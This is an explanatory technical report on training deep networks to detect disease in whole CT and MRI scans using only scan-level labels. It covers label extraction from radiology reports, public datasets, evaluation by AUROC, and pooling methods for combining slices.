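# Reliability and safety of deep learning on whole CT and MRI scans trained only with scan-level labels

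## Scan-level labels and what a model is asked to do with them

Computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) both produce a three-dimensional picture of part of the body, stored as a stack of flat images called slices. Researchers train deep neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit labelled examples, to detect disease in these scans. The easiest label to collect is a scan-level label, which gives one answer for the whole scan, such as "haemorrhage" or "no haemorrhage", without marking where the blood is. A slice-level label gives an answer for a single slice.

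Developers often use a network trained only with scan-level labels both to classify scans and to locate disease by highlighting slices or regions. Accurate classification does not guarantee that doctors can rely on the highlighted locations, or vice versa.

### The scan and its slices

Each image in the stack, or volume, is a slice, which is a cross-section of the body at one height. A CT slice is typically a grid of 512 by 512 pixels. The spacing, or distance from one slice to the next, ranges from about 1 mm to 5 mm depending on the hospital and the purpose of the scan. A CT scanner records how strongly the tissue at each point in the grid absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

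A screen cannot usefully show that whole range at once, so radiologists view a narrow part of it, called a window. Hssayeni (2020), in *Computed Tomography Images for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Segmentation*, describes its two settings, the level (the middle of the window) and the width. With a level of 40 and a width of 80, everything below 0 appears black, everything above 80 appears white, and fresh blood looks brighter than the brain around it. Networks usually receive the windowed image too. MRI has no such absolute scale, and the brightness of a tissue depends on the scanner and its settings.

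This report uses one invented example from here on. A patient has a head CT after a fall. The scan has 34 slices, 5 mm apart, and covers 17 cm. Blood is visible only in slices 14 to 25. The only label is "haemorrhage". The scan's proportions are ordinary. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the head CTs in a large public collection have 20 to 60 slices, and that a bleed there extends over 12 contiguous slices on average.

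### Why slice-level labels cost so much

To label the example slice by slice, a radiologist has to decide 34 times whether blood is visible, and the slices at the edges of the bleed are hard to judge. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) recruited 60 volunteer neuroradiologists for that public collection, and they marked 874,035 images from 25,312 head CTs, an average of more than 14,000 images each.

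Scans of other body parts can be far longer. *The RSNA Pulmonary Embolism CT Dataset* (Colak, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of chest scans for pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) that took thousands of radiologist-hours. Of 650 radiologists who answered a call for volunteers, the organisers invited 190 to train, and 86 passed a test on 20 practice scans. These readers marked only whether each slice showed a clot. The organisers considered asking for boxes around the clots but decided against it, because boxes would have taken too long and they expected readers to disagree about them. Even so, they had the resources for only one reader per training scan, and kept the three-reader consensus for the test scans.

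Rudie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset*, chose not to outline injuries for similar reasons. Abdominal injuries have ill-defined borders, and two readers would probably draw them differently. They collected slice-level labels only for injuries of the bowel and its mesentery (the tissue that carries its blood vessels) and for active bleeding, which can be subtle and may show on just a few images.

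The slice-level labels still contain errors after all this work. *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common error in the head CT collection was a reader marking a single image on behalf of the whole scan. In the example, that would leave 11 of the 12 bleeding slices labelled as clean. The next most common error was carrying the label past the last slice with visible blood. Both errors affect any test of a model that treats slice-level labels as the truth.

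A scan-level label can often be taken from the report a radiologist already wrote when reading the scan. A program can search the text for words such as "haemorrhage" or "haematoma" and for negating words nearby, though the resulting labels contain errors. Chilamkurthy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Critical Findings*, gathered 313,318 head CTs with their reports and used rules to extract findings from the text. Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Weak Supervision of Deep Learning Models for Head CT*, needed under ten hours of a clinician's time to label thousands of scans from their reports.

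### What a scan-level label implies about the slices

Most work on training with scan-level labels belongs to multiple instance learning (MIL), in which only groups of items have labels. Each group is called a bag and its members are called instances. Here the scan is the bag and the instances are usually slices, though some models use smaller patches or three-dimensional blocks.

A rule has to connect the label of the bag to its contents. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, give the usual one, the standard MIL assumption: a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Write *y*ⱼ = 1 if slice *j* shows blood and *y*ⱼ = 0 if it does not. The label of the example scan is then

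Y = max(*y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*₃₄),

which equals 1 because *y*₁₄ to *y*₂₅ equal 1. It would equal 1 just as well if only slice 14 showed blood.

Under this rule, the two labels give very different amounts of information about individual slices. "No haemorrhage" means that none of the 34 slices shows blood. "Haemorrhage" rules out only that pattern, leaving 2³⁴ − 1 others, about 17 billion. Even if the developer also assumes that the blood fills one unbroken run of slices, 595 patterns remain.

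Training narrows this down across thousands of scans, as the network comes to respond to whatever is common in positive scans and rare in negative ones. Blood fits that description, but other findings may too. Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required*, list a shift of the brain's midline, a haematoma outside the skull and signs of earlier surgery as findings that may accompany haemorrhage in the training data, and point out that a scan-level label may not be enough to distinguish them from haemorrhage. A feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the disease is called a shortcut. Slice-level labels rule out shortcuts in slices without blood, but other shortcuts can remain.

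The standard assumption also fits some diseases better than others. A haemorrhage or a clot appears in some slices and not others, and a single slice can justify the diagnosis. Harvey and colleagues note in their benchmark that the signs of Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, are probably spread across many slices, and that the diagnosis draws on clinical knowledge beyond the image. A scan-level label for Alzheimer's disease can still be used for training, but there may be no clear answer to which slices show the disease.

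### From 34 slices to one answer

Most of these networks process a scan in three stages. An encoder turns each slice into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Pooling combines the slice vectors into one vector for the whole scan. A classifier turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability of disease.

In their work on Normal Guidance, Harvey and colleagues used an encoder that was trained on everyday photographs and produces 768 numbers per slice. They kept it frozen, meaning they did not train it further on the CT scans. For the example scan, such an encoder produces 34 lists of 768 numbers. Pooling combines these into one list of 768, and the classifier turns that list into a single score, say 0.93. Some designs instead score each slice first and then pool the 34 scores.

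Pooling can simply take the average or the largest value at each position across the slice vectors, or it can be learned. In attention-based pooling, the network computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the 34 slices, and the weights sum to 1. The pooled vector is the weighted average of the slice vectors. Equal weights would be about 0.03 each. If the network gave slices 14 to 25 a weight of 0.08 each, 96 per cent of the total weight would be on the slices that show the bleed.

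The highlighted slices usually come from the attention weights, so it matters how the network learns them. During training, the computer compares the score of 0.93 with the label 1 and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. That comparison is the only feedback. Nobody checks the attention weights against slices 14 to 25, because scan-level labels don't record where the blood is. The weights therefore become a better guide to the blood only to the extent that this brings the scan's score closer to its label.

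### Measuring how good the scores are

Papers in this field often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, researchers choose a threshold and call every scan that scores above it positive. They record the sensitivity (the share of diseased scans called positive) and the specificity (the share of healthy scans called negative), then repeat this for every other threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply the AUROC by 100.

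Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three scans with haemorrhage, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two scans without it. The positive scan has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a positive and a negative scan, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC can also be computed within a single scan. Slices 14 to 25 are the positive cases, the other 22 slices are the negative cases, and the attention weights are the scores. This gives 264 pairs of positive and negative slices to compare. A paper may report two AUROCs for one model, one for ranking scans and one for ranking slices, so a reader has to check which one a value refers to.

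AUROC does not take into account how common the disease is, which strongly affects what share of a model's alarms are real. Chilamkurthy and colleagues tested their algorithms on a random sample of 21,095 scans, of which 11.8 per cent showed haemorrhage, and on the public CQ500 collection. In one batch of CQ500, they had raised the share to 61.4 per cent by selecting reports that mentioned bleeding or fractures. If a model had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 on both, a little over half of its alarms would be real in the random sample, compared with 93 per cent in the enriched batch.

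### Three questions for one model

A user can ask three things about the example scan, and a separate kind of evidence answers each one.

Detection means deciding whether disease is present. The model outputs a score, and researchers check it against scan-level labels, the same kind they used for training.

Localisation means identifying which slices show the bleed. In the example scan these are slices 14 to 25, and confirming this requires slice-level labels. A model can correctly score the scan as positive while giving most weight to the wrong slices, such as 5 to 8. It can also pick roughly the right slices for a poor reason. The middle of the example stack, slices 17 and 18, lies inside the bleed, so a rule that always picked the middle would do well here without using the image.

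A highlight is faithful if the highlighted slices caused the model's answer, and comparing them with a radiologist's marks does not establish this. In attention-based pooling with a linear classifier, a slice's contribution to the scan's score is its attention weight multiplied by the classifier's score for that slice's vector. Suppose slice 20, full of blood, has a weight of 0.30 and a classifier score of 0.5, while slice 30, with a swollen scalp and no blood, has a weight of 0.10 and a classifier score of 6. Slice 20 adds 0.15 and slice 30 adds 0.60, so the answer comes mostly from the scalp even though the highlight falls on the blood. Finding this out requires changing the input, for example by removing slices 14 to 25 and running the model again.

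Terminology varies between papers. Teneggi and colleagues, for example, use "examination-level hemorrhage detection" to mean picking out the slices with blood, which is localisation in this report's terms.

Each kind of wrong answer can harm patients differently. If doctors rely on a model that misses a haemorrhage, a bleed that can paralyse or kill goes untreated. Saab and colleagues note that doctors must rule out haemorrhage before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, which may make a bleed worse. A false alarm can lead to needless treatment, which for pulmonary embolism carries its own risks, as Colak and colleagues warn, and in a queue sorted by urgency it delays another patient. If the alarm is right but the highlighted slices are wrong or incomplete, a hurried reader may find those slices clean and dismiss a real bleed, or find one bleed there and miss a second elsewhere.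 An unfaithful highlight causes harm later, because staff come to believe the model responds to blood when it responds to swollen scalps, and they keep trusting it with patients who bleed without any outward injury.

### The public datasets

Nine public collections supply most of the evidence in what follows. Their labels decide which of the three questions each can help to answer.

Besides RSNA's head CTs, there are two smaller haemorrhage sets, CQ500 and CT-ICH. Three radiologists read every CQ500 scan, and the majority decided the label. *Brain Hemorrhage Extended (BHX)* (Reis, Nascimento and colleagues, 2020) later added boxes around the bleeds in CQ500. CT-ICH, which Hssayeni describes, is from one hospital in Iraq, and two radiologists outlined the blood in each slice.

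The large collections of chest and abdominal CT pair each scan with its report. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) counts 25,692 scans from 21,304 patients in CT-RATE, a chest collection, but 50,188 volumes, because a scanner can reconstruct one scan in several ways. Dividing the volumes at random into training and test sets will therefore put some patients in both. Most CT-RATE scans have 200 to 300 slices, judging by a sample of 1,000 scans in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025). RAD-ChestCT, from Duke University, has 36,316 chest scans with labels for 83 abnormalities, according to *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020). *RadAgent* (2026) reports that Duke has released only a tenth of these scans. ReXGroundingCT adds three-dimensional outlines of individual findings to some of the CT-RATE scans. The abdominal scans in *Merlin*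 (2024) come from Stanford Hospital.

| Dataset | Body part | Scans | Slices per scan | Level of the labels | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA head CT | Head | 21,744 with public labels | 20–60 | Slice | Harvey and colleagues |
| RSNA pulmonary embolism | Chest | 12,195 (7,279 in the competition's training set) | 63–1,083 in the training set | Slice and scan | Colak and colleagues; Harvey and colleagues |
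| RSNA abdominal trauma | Abdomen | 6,481 series from 4,274 patients | 41–1,727 in the competition's training set | Patient; slice for two kinds of injury only | Rudie and colleagues; Harvey and colleagues |
| CQ500 | Head | 491 | About 35 on average, in the 436 used | Scan; boxes added later | Chilamkurthy and colleagues; Teneggi and colleagues |
| CT-ICH | Head | 75 public, of 82 | About 30 | Slice, with outlines | Hssayeni |
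| CT-RATE | Chest | 25,692 | Typically 200–300 | Scan (18 findings, from reports) | *NV-Reason-CT*; *Scaling Down to Scale Up* |
| RAD-ChestCT | Chest | 36,316 (3,632 public) | Varies | Scan (83 findings, from reports) | *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes*; *RadAgent* |
| ReXGroundingCT | Chest | Part of CT-RATE | As CT-RATE | Outlines of single findings | |
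| Merlin | Abdomen | 25,494 | Varies | Scan (reports) | *NV-Reason-CT* |

In the abdominal trauma set, Rudie and colleagues collected slice-level labels only for bowel or mesenteric injury and for active bleeding, although Harvey and colleagues describe the set in the Normal Guidance paper as having a label for every slice. A patient whose only injury is a torn spleen therefore counts as injured but has no positive slice. Localisation results on this set apply only to the two labelled kinds of injury, and do not show how well a model finds damage to the liver, spleen or kidneys.

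## Obtaining scan-level labels and checking what they mean

The first decision in such a project is which labels to collect. Scan-level labels taken from radiology reports are cheaper, but they carry over the radiologist's omissions and the extraction program's errors.

### Scan-level or slice-level labels

In 2022, Teneggi and colleagues compared slice-level and scan-level labels by training one network design twice on the RSNA head CTs. Both versions used ResNet-18, a standard image network, as the encoder. The first trained on single slices with slice-level labels. The second trained on whole scans with scan-level labels and added attention-based pooling. The pooling does nothing when a scan has only one slice, and the two versions are then identical, so any difference in performance should come mainly from the labels. However, the two versions also used different optimisation methods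 and batch sizes.

Both versions trained on the same scans. The slice-trained network used 601,930 slice-level labels, and the scan-trained network used 17,388 scan-level labels, about 35 times fewer. On held-out scans from the same collection, the slice-trained network had an AUROC of 0.961, using the highest slice score as the scan's score, and the scan-trained network had an AUROC of 0.960.

The 35-fold reduction applies only to labels, since both networks needed the same number of scans. Teneggi and colleagues therefore also compared the networks using equal numbers of labels, from 12 up to about 17,000, and repeated the smaller runs up to 20 times. For classifying scans from the RSNA collection, the two networks performed similarly at most label counts, though the scan-trained networks varied more from run to run. For finding the slices with blood, the slice-trained network was clearly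 better up to about 10,000 labels. Above that, the scan-trained network did better, but this result comes from a single training run. The comparison also favours scan-level labels at that end, because 17,000 labelled scans contain some 600,000 slices to learn from, compared with 17,000 for slice-level labels.

*Examination-Level Supervision for Deep Learning–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Head CT Scans* (Teneggi, Yi and Sulam, 2023), the journal version of the study, recommends scan-level labels for collections of at least 5,000 to 10,000 labelled scans, so a hospital with 800 scans should not expect the same result.

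The experiment does not show how well scan-level training works with labels from reports, or without any slice-level labels. RSNA released only expert slice-level labels, and the scan-level labels were derived from them by the standard assumption, which makes them much cleaner than labels from reports. Teneggi and colleagues also used slice-level labels with the scan-trained network, to choose how many consecutive slices had to stand out to count as a bleed and to measure the result.

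Later studies add evidence but don't repeat the controlled design. Wu, Iorga and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Image-level CT Localization of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, trained a head CT model on labels from reports, but only after pretraining it on the RSNA slices, so their study doesn't establish how well scan-level labels work alone. Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina (2026), in *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation*, trained on scan-level and slice-level labels together and reached a scan-level AUROC of 0.980 on 1,000 held-out RSNA scans. They used a different network, different image windows and different test scans, so the gain over 0.960 may not come from the labels. They also describe a comparison by Ye and colleagues in which both kinds of label worked well for detecting haemorrhage, but slice-level labels were better for distinguishing its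 subtypes. The 2022 result is therefore reasonable guidance for a yes-or-no haemorrhage label and a large collection, but weaker guidance for finer questions.

Longer scans are probably harder to learn from. A head CT of 34 slices has one label for about 9 million pixels, and an abdominal CT of 300 slices has one label for about 79 million. *Weakly-supervised Kidney Tumor Classification from CT Scans with Multi-Instance Learning* (2026) calls this a low supervision ratio, meaning little label information for the size of the input. Its method raises the ratio by discarding the parts of the scan far from the kidneys before training.

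### Getting labels from reports

In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) tested whether labels from reports can replace labels made by hand. Clinicians wrote an average of 14 short rules per task to label exams from the report text. One rule marked a chest radiograph as abnormal if its report contained a word beginning with "pneumo". A statistical model estimated each rule's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the rules and combined their votes into one probability.

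On 4,000 head CTs, a network trained on these labels performed about as well as one trained on hand labels for the same scans, with no statistically significant difference. The rules took a clinician less than eight hours. Labelling the 4,000 scans by hand would take about 440 hours at the 6 minutes 38 seconds per scan that Dunnmon and colleagues assume.

Haemorrhage is easy to label from reports because radiologists use very consistent terms for it. In the same study, rules for finding any abnormality on a chest radiograph left many reports unlabelled, and labelling those required a further text model.

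Developers now often use language models for this step. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (Durugöl, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents STAT, a method that uses a language model to extract findings from chest and abdominal CT reports. To illustrate its steps, suppose the radiologist wrote this about the example scan: "Acute subdural haematoma on the left, 8 mm. No midline shift. Possible contusion in the right frontal lobe."

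The first step is to list the findings. The language model rewrites each sentence as separate entries, here subdural haematoma, midline shift and contusion. Radiologists use many names for the same finding, so the developer then has to merge them. In the reports of CT-RATE, the public chest CT collection, STAT produced 20,577 distinct names and reduced them to 14,619 findings by merging those with nearly the same meaning. A rule kept opposites such as "enlarged" and "reduced" from being merged, since text-matching software tends to treat them as similar.

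The second step labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain. STAT counts "consistent with" as present and "possible" or "may" as uncertain. If a radiologist mentions a finding several times in one report, a single "present" is enough to label it present. Findings the radiologist did not mention get a fourth label, unmentioned.

The status then decides what the network learns from the scan. For each scan and finding, the training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

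−*w* · log σ(*y* · *z*),

where *z* is the network's score, σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1, *y* is +1 for a positive target and −1 for a negative one, and the weight *w* sets how much the case counts.

| Status | Finding in the example | Target *y* | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Subdural haematoma | +1 | 1 |
| Absent | Midline shift | −1 | 1 |
| Unmentioned | Skull fracture | −1 | 0.3 |
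| Uncertain | Contusion | None | 0 |

If the network gives the unmentioned skull fracture a score of 2, the loss is 0.64. If the radiologist had written "no fracture", the loss would be 2.13. The unmentioned fracture gets a lower weight because there may have been a fracture that the radiologist did not write down.

The third step records the location the radiologist stated, here the left side. In STAT, this step made little difference to how well the network classified scans, but it changed which regions the network highlighted. But location matters a great deal for getting the label right. Durugöl and colleagues compared their extracted findings with the labels distributed with CT-RATE, which a different text classifier had extracted from the same reports. For calcified coronary arteries, the two sets agreed no better than chance when the comparison used only the name of the finding, because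 the language model had recorded the finding as "atheroma plaque" and put the artery in the location field. Agreement was good once they included the location.

The remaining decision for the label "haemorrhage" is which findings count. A simple search for "haematoma" would include subdural haematoma, which clearly counts, but also scalp haematoma, which does not.

### Which extraction errors matter

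Durugöl and colleagues tested how much each part of the label extraction contributes. They froze the image and text encoders and trained only a small layer between them, so that differences in the scores would come from the labels. The scores below are AUROCs multiplied by 100 and averaged over 18 findings in CT-RATE.

| What the network trained on | AUROC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Findings with their status | 87.7 |
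| The same, with "absent" mentions left out | 87.5 |
| The same, with a random fifth of the statuses flipped | 86.5 |
| Names of findings without any status | 85.1 |
| Report sentences | 83.3 |
| Whole reports | 63.5 |

Leaving out mentions of absent findings barely lowered performance. Those findings were then treated as unmentioned, so they still counted as negative, but with a lower weight. Flipping a fifth of the statuses at random lowered performance by 1.2 points, a small drop for so many errors.

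Ignoring the status lowered AUROC by 2.6 points on average and by far more for some findings. Without a status, "no pericardial effusion" counts as a positive label for an effusion (fluid around the heart). CT-RATE radiologists rule out pericardial effusion in 17,781 of the training scans and report it in 1,553, so about 92 per cent of the positive labels for it would be wrong. The AUROC for pericardial effusion fell from 94.8 to 73.6, while the AUROC for hiatal hernia did not change.

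The average is therefore a poor guide to any one label. A network trained on thousands of scans can still learn the common pattern if the label errors are random, because they are spread over all kinds of scan. If the errors always fall on the same finding or the same kind of patient, the network can learn the errors too.

A physician co-author also checked 500 sentences from CT-RATE reports against the extracted findings. Of 709 findings, 92 per cent were correct and 4 per cent would have given the network a wrong target. Half of these wrong targets arose because radiologists wrote that there was no lymph node of pathological size and the language model recorded that there was no lymph node, which is false for nearly every chest. A low error rate can therefore hide a systematic error in one label. The check compared the findings only with the report text, so it could not reveal a radiologist's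 mistake.

### How a correct reading of the report still gives a wrong label

Radiologists do not list everything a scan shows. A radiologist looking for fresh blood after a fall may not mention a small, old infarct (an area of tissue that died when its blood supply failed). Labelling every unmentioned finding as absent turns these omissions into false negatives. A stated negative can also be unreliable, because much report text is standard wording. In CT-RATE, 59 per cent of the sentences in the validation reports occur word for word in at least 50 training reports.

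Test results also depend on how unmentioned findings are treated. On Merlin's abdominal scans, STAT scored 92.3 when Durugöl and colleagues skipped scans whose report did not mention the finding, as earlier studies had done, and 88.9 when they counted those scans as negative. Papers that treat these scans differently therefore cannot be compared on this test. Neither score is clearly the right one, because counting the scans as negative mislabels some that show unreported disease, while skipping them removes many of the ordinary scans a model would be used on.

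Radiologists may also tend to report two findings together. Dahal and Lo (2026), in *CT-IDP*, measured organs in abdominal CTs and trained a simple classifier on the measurements, so they could see which ones it used. For an enlarged liver, the third most influential measurement was the difference in brightness between liver and spleen, which is a sign of a fatty liver and does not measure size. They suspect that the labels, which came from reports, captured enlarged livers mainly where the radiologist also mentioned fat. The classifier did worse than an image-based network on this finding at another hospital, but Dahal and Lo note that liver tumours among that hospital's patients may also have contributed, and they have not yet separated the two causes. The same dependence would be much harder to notice in an ordinary deep network, because its features don't correspond to named measurements.

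Definitions can also differ. Lymphadenopathy means abnormally enlarged lymph nodes, but the size that counts as abnormal is partly a choice. CT-RATE's own labels mark it as present in 25 per cent of scans, while STAT's extraction from the same reports finds it in 6 per cent. Durugöl and colleagues measured agreement between the two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.98 for hiatal hernia and 0.29 for lymphadenopathy. With labelling rates of 25 and 6 per cent, kappa cannot exceed about 0.32, even if every scan in the smaller group is also in the larger one. The low kappa is therefore consistent with one definition being stricter than the other, and need not mean that either program made many random mistakes.

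Such a difference can look like a difference in model quality. Durugöl and colleagues trained the same small layer once on CT-RATE's labels and once on their extracted findings, then tested both versions on RAD-ChestCT, the chest collection from Duke. The version trained on extracted findings scored 1.1 points higher on average over 16 findings. Most of this lead came from pulmonary fibrotic sequela (scarring left by earlier lung disease), which the two collections label differently, and the versions were about equal on the other 15 findings. On pulmonary fibrotic sequela, the version trained on CT-RATE's labels scored 76.2 on CT-RATE and 61.9 on RAD-ChestCT, while the version trained on extracted findings scored 74.2 and 83.1.

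Finally, a single positive label can cover very different amounts of disease. In one of Dahal and Lo's test collections, radiologists had reported a kidney cyst in 398 scans, but in 248 of them the measured volume was below 2 cubic centimetres. Their classifier's AUROC was 0.56 for all cysts and 0.94 for cysts of at least 5 cubic centimetres. The classifier mostly had difficulty with very small cysts, so the 0.56 alone understates how well it detects larger ones.

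### When one slice can carry the label

A label can be accurate for the scan and still not fit the standard MIL assumption. Labels for haemorrhage and small infarcts do fit it. In their benchmark, Harvey and colleagues studied covert brain infarcts, which cause no outward symptoms. Many are under 1 cm across, so a few slices out of 179 may contain all the evidence for the diagnosis.

If the radiologist overlooks a covert infarct or does not think it worth mentioning, the label will be wrong, and nothing else in the scan will reveal the error. None of the networks that Harvey and colleagues tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.69 for covert infarcts. They suggest that averaging over all slices may have diluted the signal in some designs, and that the program that extracted labels from reports may have made errors.

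Alzheimer's disease does not fit the assumption, because the label describes the patient. In OASIS-3, one of the benchmark's collections, the label comes from a clinical dementia rating, and a scan counts as positive if the diagnosis fell between 80 days before the scan and 365 days after it. In ADNI1, another collection, the label is the patient's diagnostic group on joining the study. White matter disease fits the assumption better than Alzheimer's disease but less well than infarcts, because it usually appears on both sides of the brain in typical regions and on several slices.

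The assumption can hold for a complete scan but fail for part of it. Developers often train on a random part of each scan to add variety or save memory, and Teneggi and colleagues sampled as few as 10 slices at a time. For the example scan, 10 random slices out of 34 would miss all 12 slices with blood about 0.5 per cent of the time. If the bleed covered only two slices, they would miss it 49 per cent of the time, and the network would then train on slices without blood labelled "haemorrhage". Teneggi and colleagues estimated that their sampling made at most 0.4 per cent of positive labels wrong, but they needed slice-level labels to calculate this. Cropping a scan to one organ carries the same risk if the disease extends beyond that organ.

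### Checks to run before training

The first check is whether labels and scans belong together. Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina could not match 18 of the 491 patients in CQ500's label file to any images. Harvey and colleagues found one scan in both the training and test sets of a subset of RSNA's head CTs that several earlier studies had used.

Next, for each finding, the developer should count the reports in which it is present, absent, uncertain and unmentioned, and record how training and testing treat each status. Pericardial effusion shows why each finding needs its own counts. If reports almost never mention a finding unless it is present, its negative labels are inferred from the lack of a mention, and a radiologist should look at some of those scans.

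A clinician should then check labels against the reports, sampling positive and negative labels separately. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have an infarct, and the extraction finds all of them but also wrongly labels 1 per cent of the other 9,500 as positive. It is 99 per cent accurate, but 95 of its 595 positive labels (16 per cent) are wrong. A random sample of 500 reports would contain only about 30 positive labels, too few to measure this error rate well.

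Running a second extraction program on the same reports can show where definitions are unclear. Dahal and Lo did this for one of their test collections with two language models, and left a finding out of the evaluation wherever the two disagreed or the report gave no evidence. That removes errors, but it probably also removes ambiguous cases, so a test on the remaining cases may be too easy. It is better to use the disagreements to find labels that need a written definition, and to compare the share of positive scans across all the collections the model will use.

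The developer can count how often each pair of findings occurs in the same scan. If nearly every enlarged liver in the training set is also labelled fatty, the network may learn to detect enlargement from fat instead of size. The developer can then collect scans of enlarged livers without fat, or at least report results on them separately.

Reports can be wrong too, so a radiologist should read some of the scans without seeing the labels and record the size of any disease. For CQ500, Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina compared the readers' majority vote with the boxes added later. The two disagreed on 56 of 473 scans, which they attribute to incomplete boxes. Incomplete boxes could explain the 31 scans that the readers called positive but that have no box. They do not explain the other 25, which have boxes although the readers' majority saw no haemorrhage, so those scans need to be checked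 again.

The last item is a set of scans with slice-level labels, kept out of training and used later to check the slices the model highlights. Teneggi and colleagues used 1,000 such scans, with about 35,000 slice-level labels, less than 6 per cent of the number they needed to train on slices.

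## Combining the evidence from many slices

The developer has to choose a pooling method to combine the slice vectors into one. The choice often barely changes the accuracy of the scan's score, but it affects what the network can learn about individual slices.

### Max, mean and log-sum-exp

Write *h*ⱼₘ for the *m*-th number in the vector of slice *j*, *S* for the number of slices and *z*ₘ for the *m*-th number of the pooled vector. Max pooling keeps the largest value at each position and mean pooling takes the average:

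*z*ₘ = max(*h*₁ₘ, …, *h*ₛₘ) for max pooling,

*z*ₘ = (*h*₁ₘ + … + *h*ₛₘ) / *S* for mean pooling.

Log-sum-exp pooling lies between the two:

*z*ₘ = (1/*r*) · log[(exp(*r* · *h*₁ₘ) + … + exp(*r* · *h*ₛₘ)) / *S*].

The developer sets the number *r* in advance. *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), a paper on land-cover mapping, explains that the result approaches the mean when *r* is close to 0 and the maximum when *r* is large.

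Suppose one of the encoder's 768 numbers is 2 in every slice that shows fresh blood and 0 in every other slice. The pooled value then depends on the size of the bleed.

| Pooling | Blood in 12 of 34 slices | Blood in 1 of 34 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Log-sum-exp, *r* = 1 | 1.18 | 0.17 |
| Log-sum-exp, *r* = 5 | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| Max | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Mean pooling nearly erases the signal from a bleed that shows on only one slice. Max pooling preserves that signal, but it gives the same result for a healthy scan in which a streak artefact produces an equally high score on one slice.

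Max pooling is also harder to train, because only the slice that supplied the maximum contributes to a scan's weight update. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, warn that training on a maximum over instance (here, slice) labels leads to vanishing gradients, where the updates become too small for the network to learn.

### Attention pooling

Ilse and colleagues proposed a weighted average whose weights the network learns. The pooled vector is *z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₛ*h*ₛ, and the weight of slice *j* is

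*a*ⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / (exp(*e*₁) + … + exp(*e*ₛ)), where *e*ⱼ = **w**ᵀ tanh(**V***h*ⱼ).

The matrix **V** turns the slice's 768 numbers into a shorter list. The tanh function maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1, and the vector **w** combines the entries into one relevance score, *e*ⱼ. Training sets the values of **V** and **w**. The exponentials make all the weights positive, and the division makes them sum to 1.

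If *e*ⱼ is 2 for the 12 slices with blood and 0 for the rest, each slice with blood gets a weight of 0.067 and each other slice 0.009. Together, the 12 slices with blood have about 80 per cent of the weight, and the pooled value of the blood-sensitive number from the table is 1.60. If all the relevance scores are equal, attention pooling is the same as mean pooling.

Ilse and colleagues also describe a gated version, which multiplies the output of tanh by a second learned factor between 0 and 1. They added this factor because tanh is almost a straight line between −1 and 1, and they worried that it could not express complicated relations.

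None of these methods takes the order of the slices into account, so shuffling the 34 slices would leave the pooled vector unchanged. Ilse and colleagues intended this, since their formulation treats the instances as unordered and independent, but the slices of a scan are ordered and depend on one another.

### Using neighbouring slices

Slices next to each other usually have the same label. Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Sm*, use this by smoothing the slice vectors before attention pooling. They replace the vectors *h*ⱼ with new vectors *g*ⱼ that minimise

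α · (‖*g*₁ − *g*₂‖² + ‖*g*₂ − *g*₃‖² + … + ‖*g*ₛ₋₁ − *g*ₛ‖²) + (1 − α) · (‖*h*₁ − *g*₁‖² + … + ‖*h*ₛ − *g*ₛ‖²).

The first bracket penalises differences between neighbours, and the second penalises departures from the original vectors. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The exact solution is *g* = (**I** + γ**L**)⁻¹*h*, where γ = α/(1 − α), **I** is the identity matrix and **L** is a matrix that records which slices are neighbours. Inverting a matrix takes a lot of computation when a bag has thousands of instances, so Castro-Macías and colleagues approximate the solution with ten rounds of averaging. They start α at 0.5 and adjust it during training.

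With α at 0.5, smoothing lowers a lone slice with a value of 1 among zeros to 0.45 and raises its two neighbours to 0.17. In a run of 12 slices at 1, the middle slices stay close to 1 and the two end slices drop to 0.72. Smoothing suppresses isolated spikes and mostly preserves the signal from a bleed of ordinary length, but it also weakens the signal from a real bleed that shows on only one slice.

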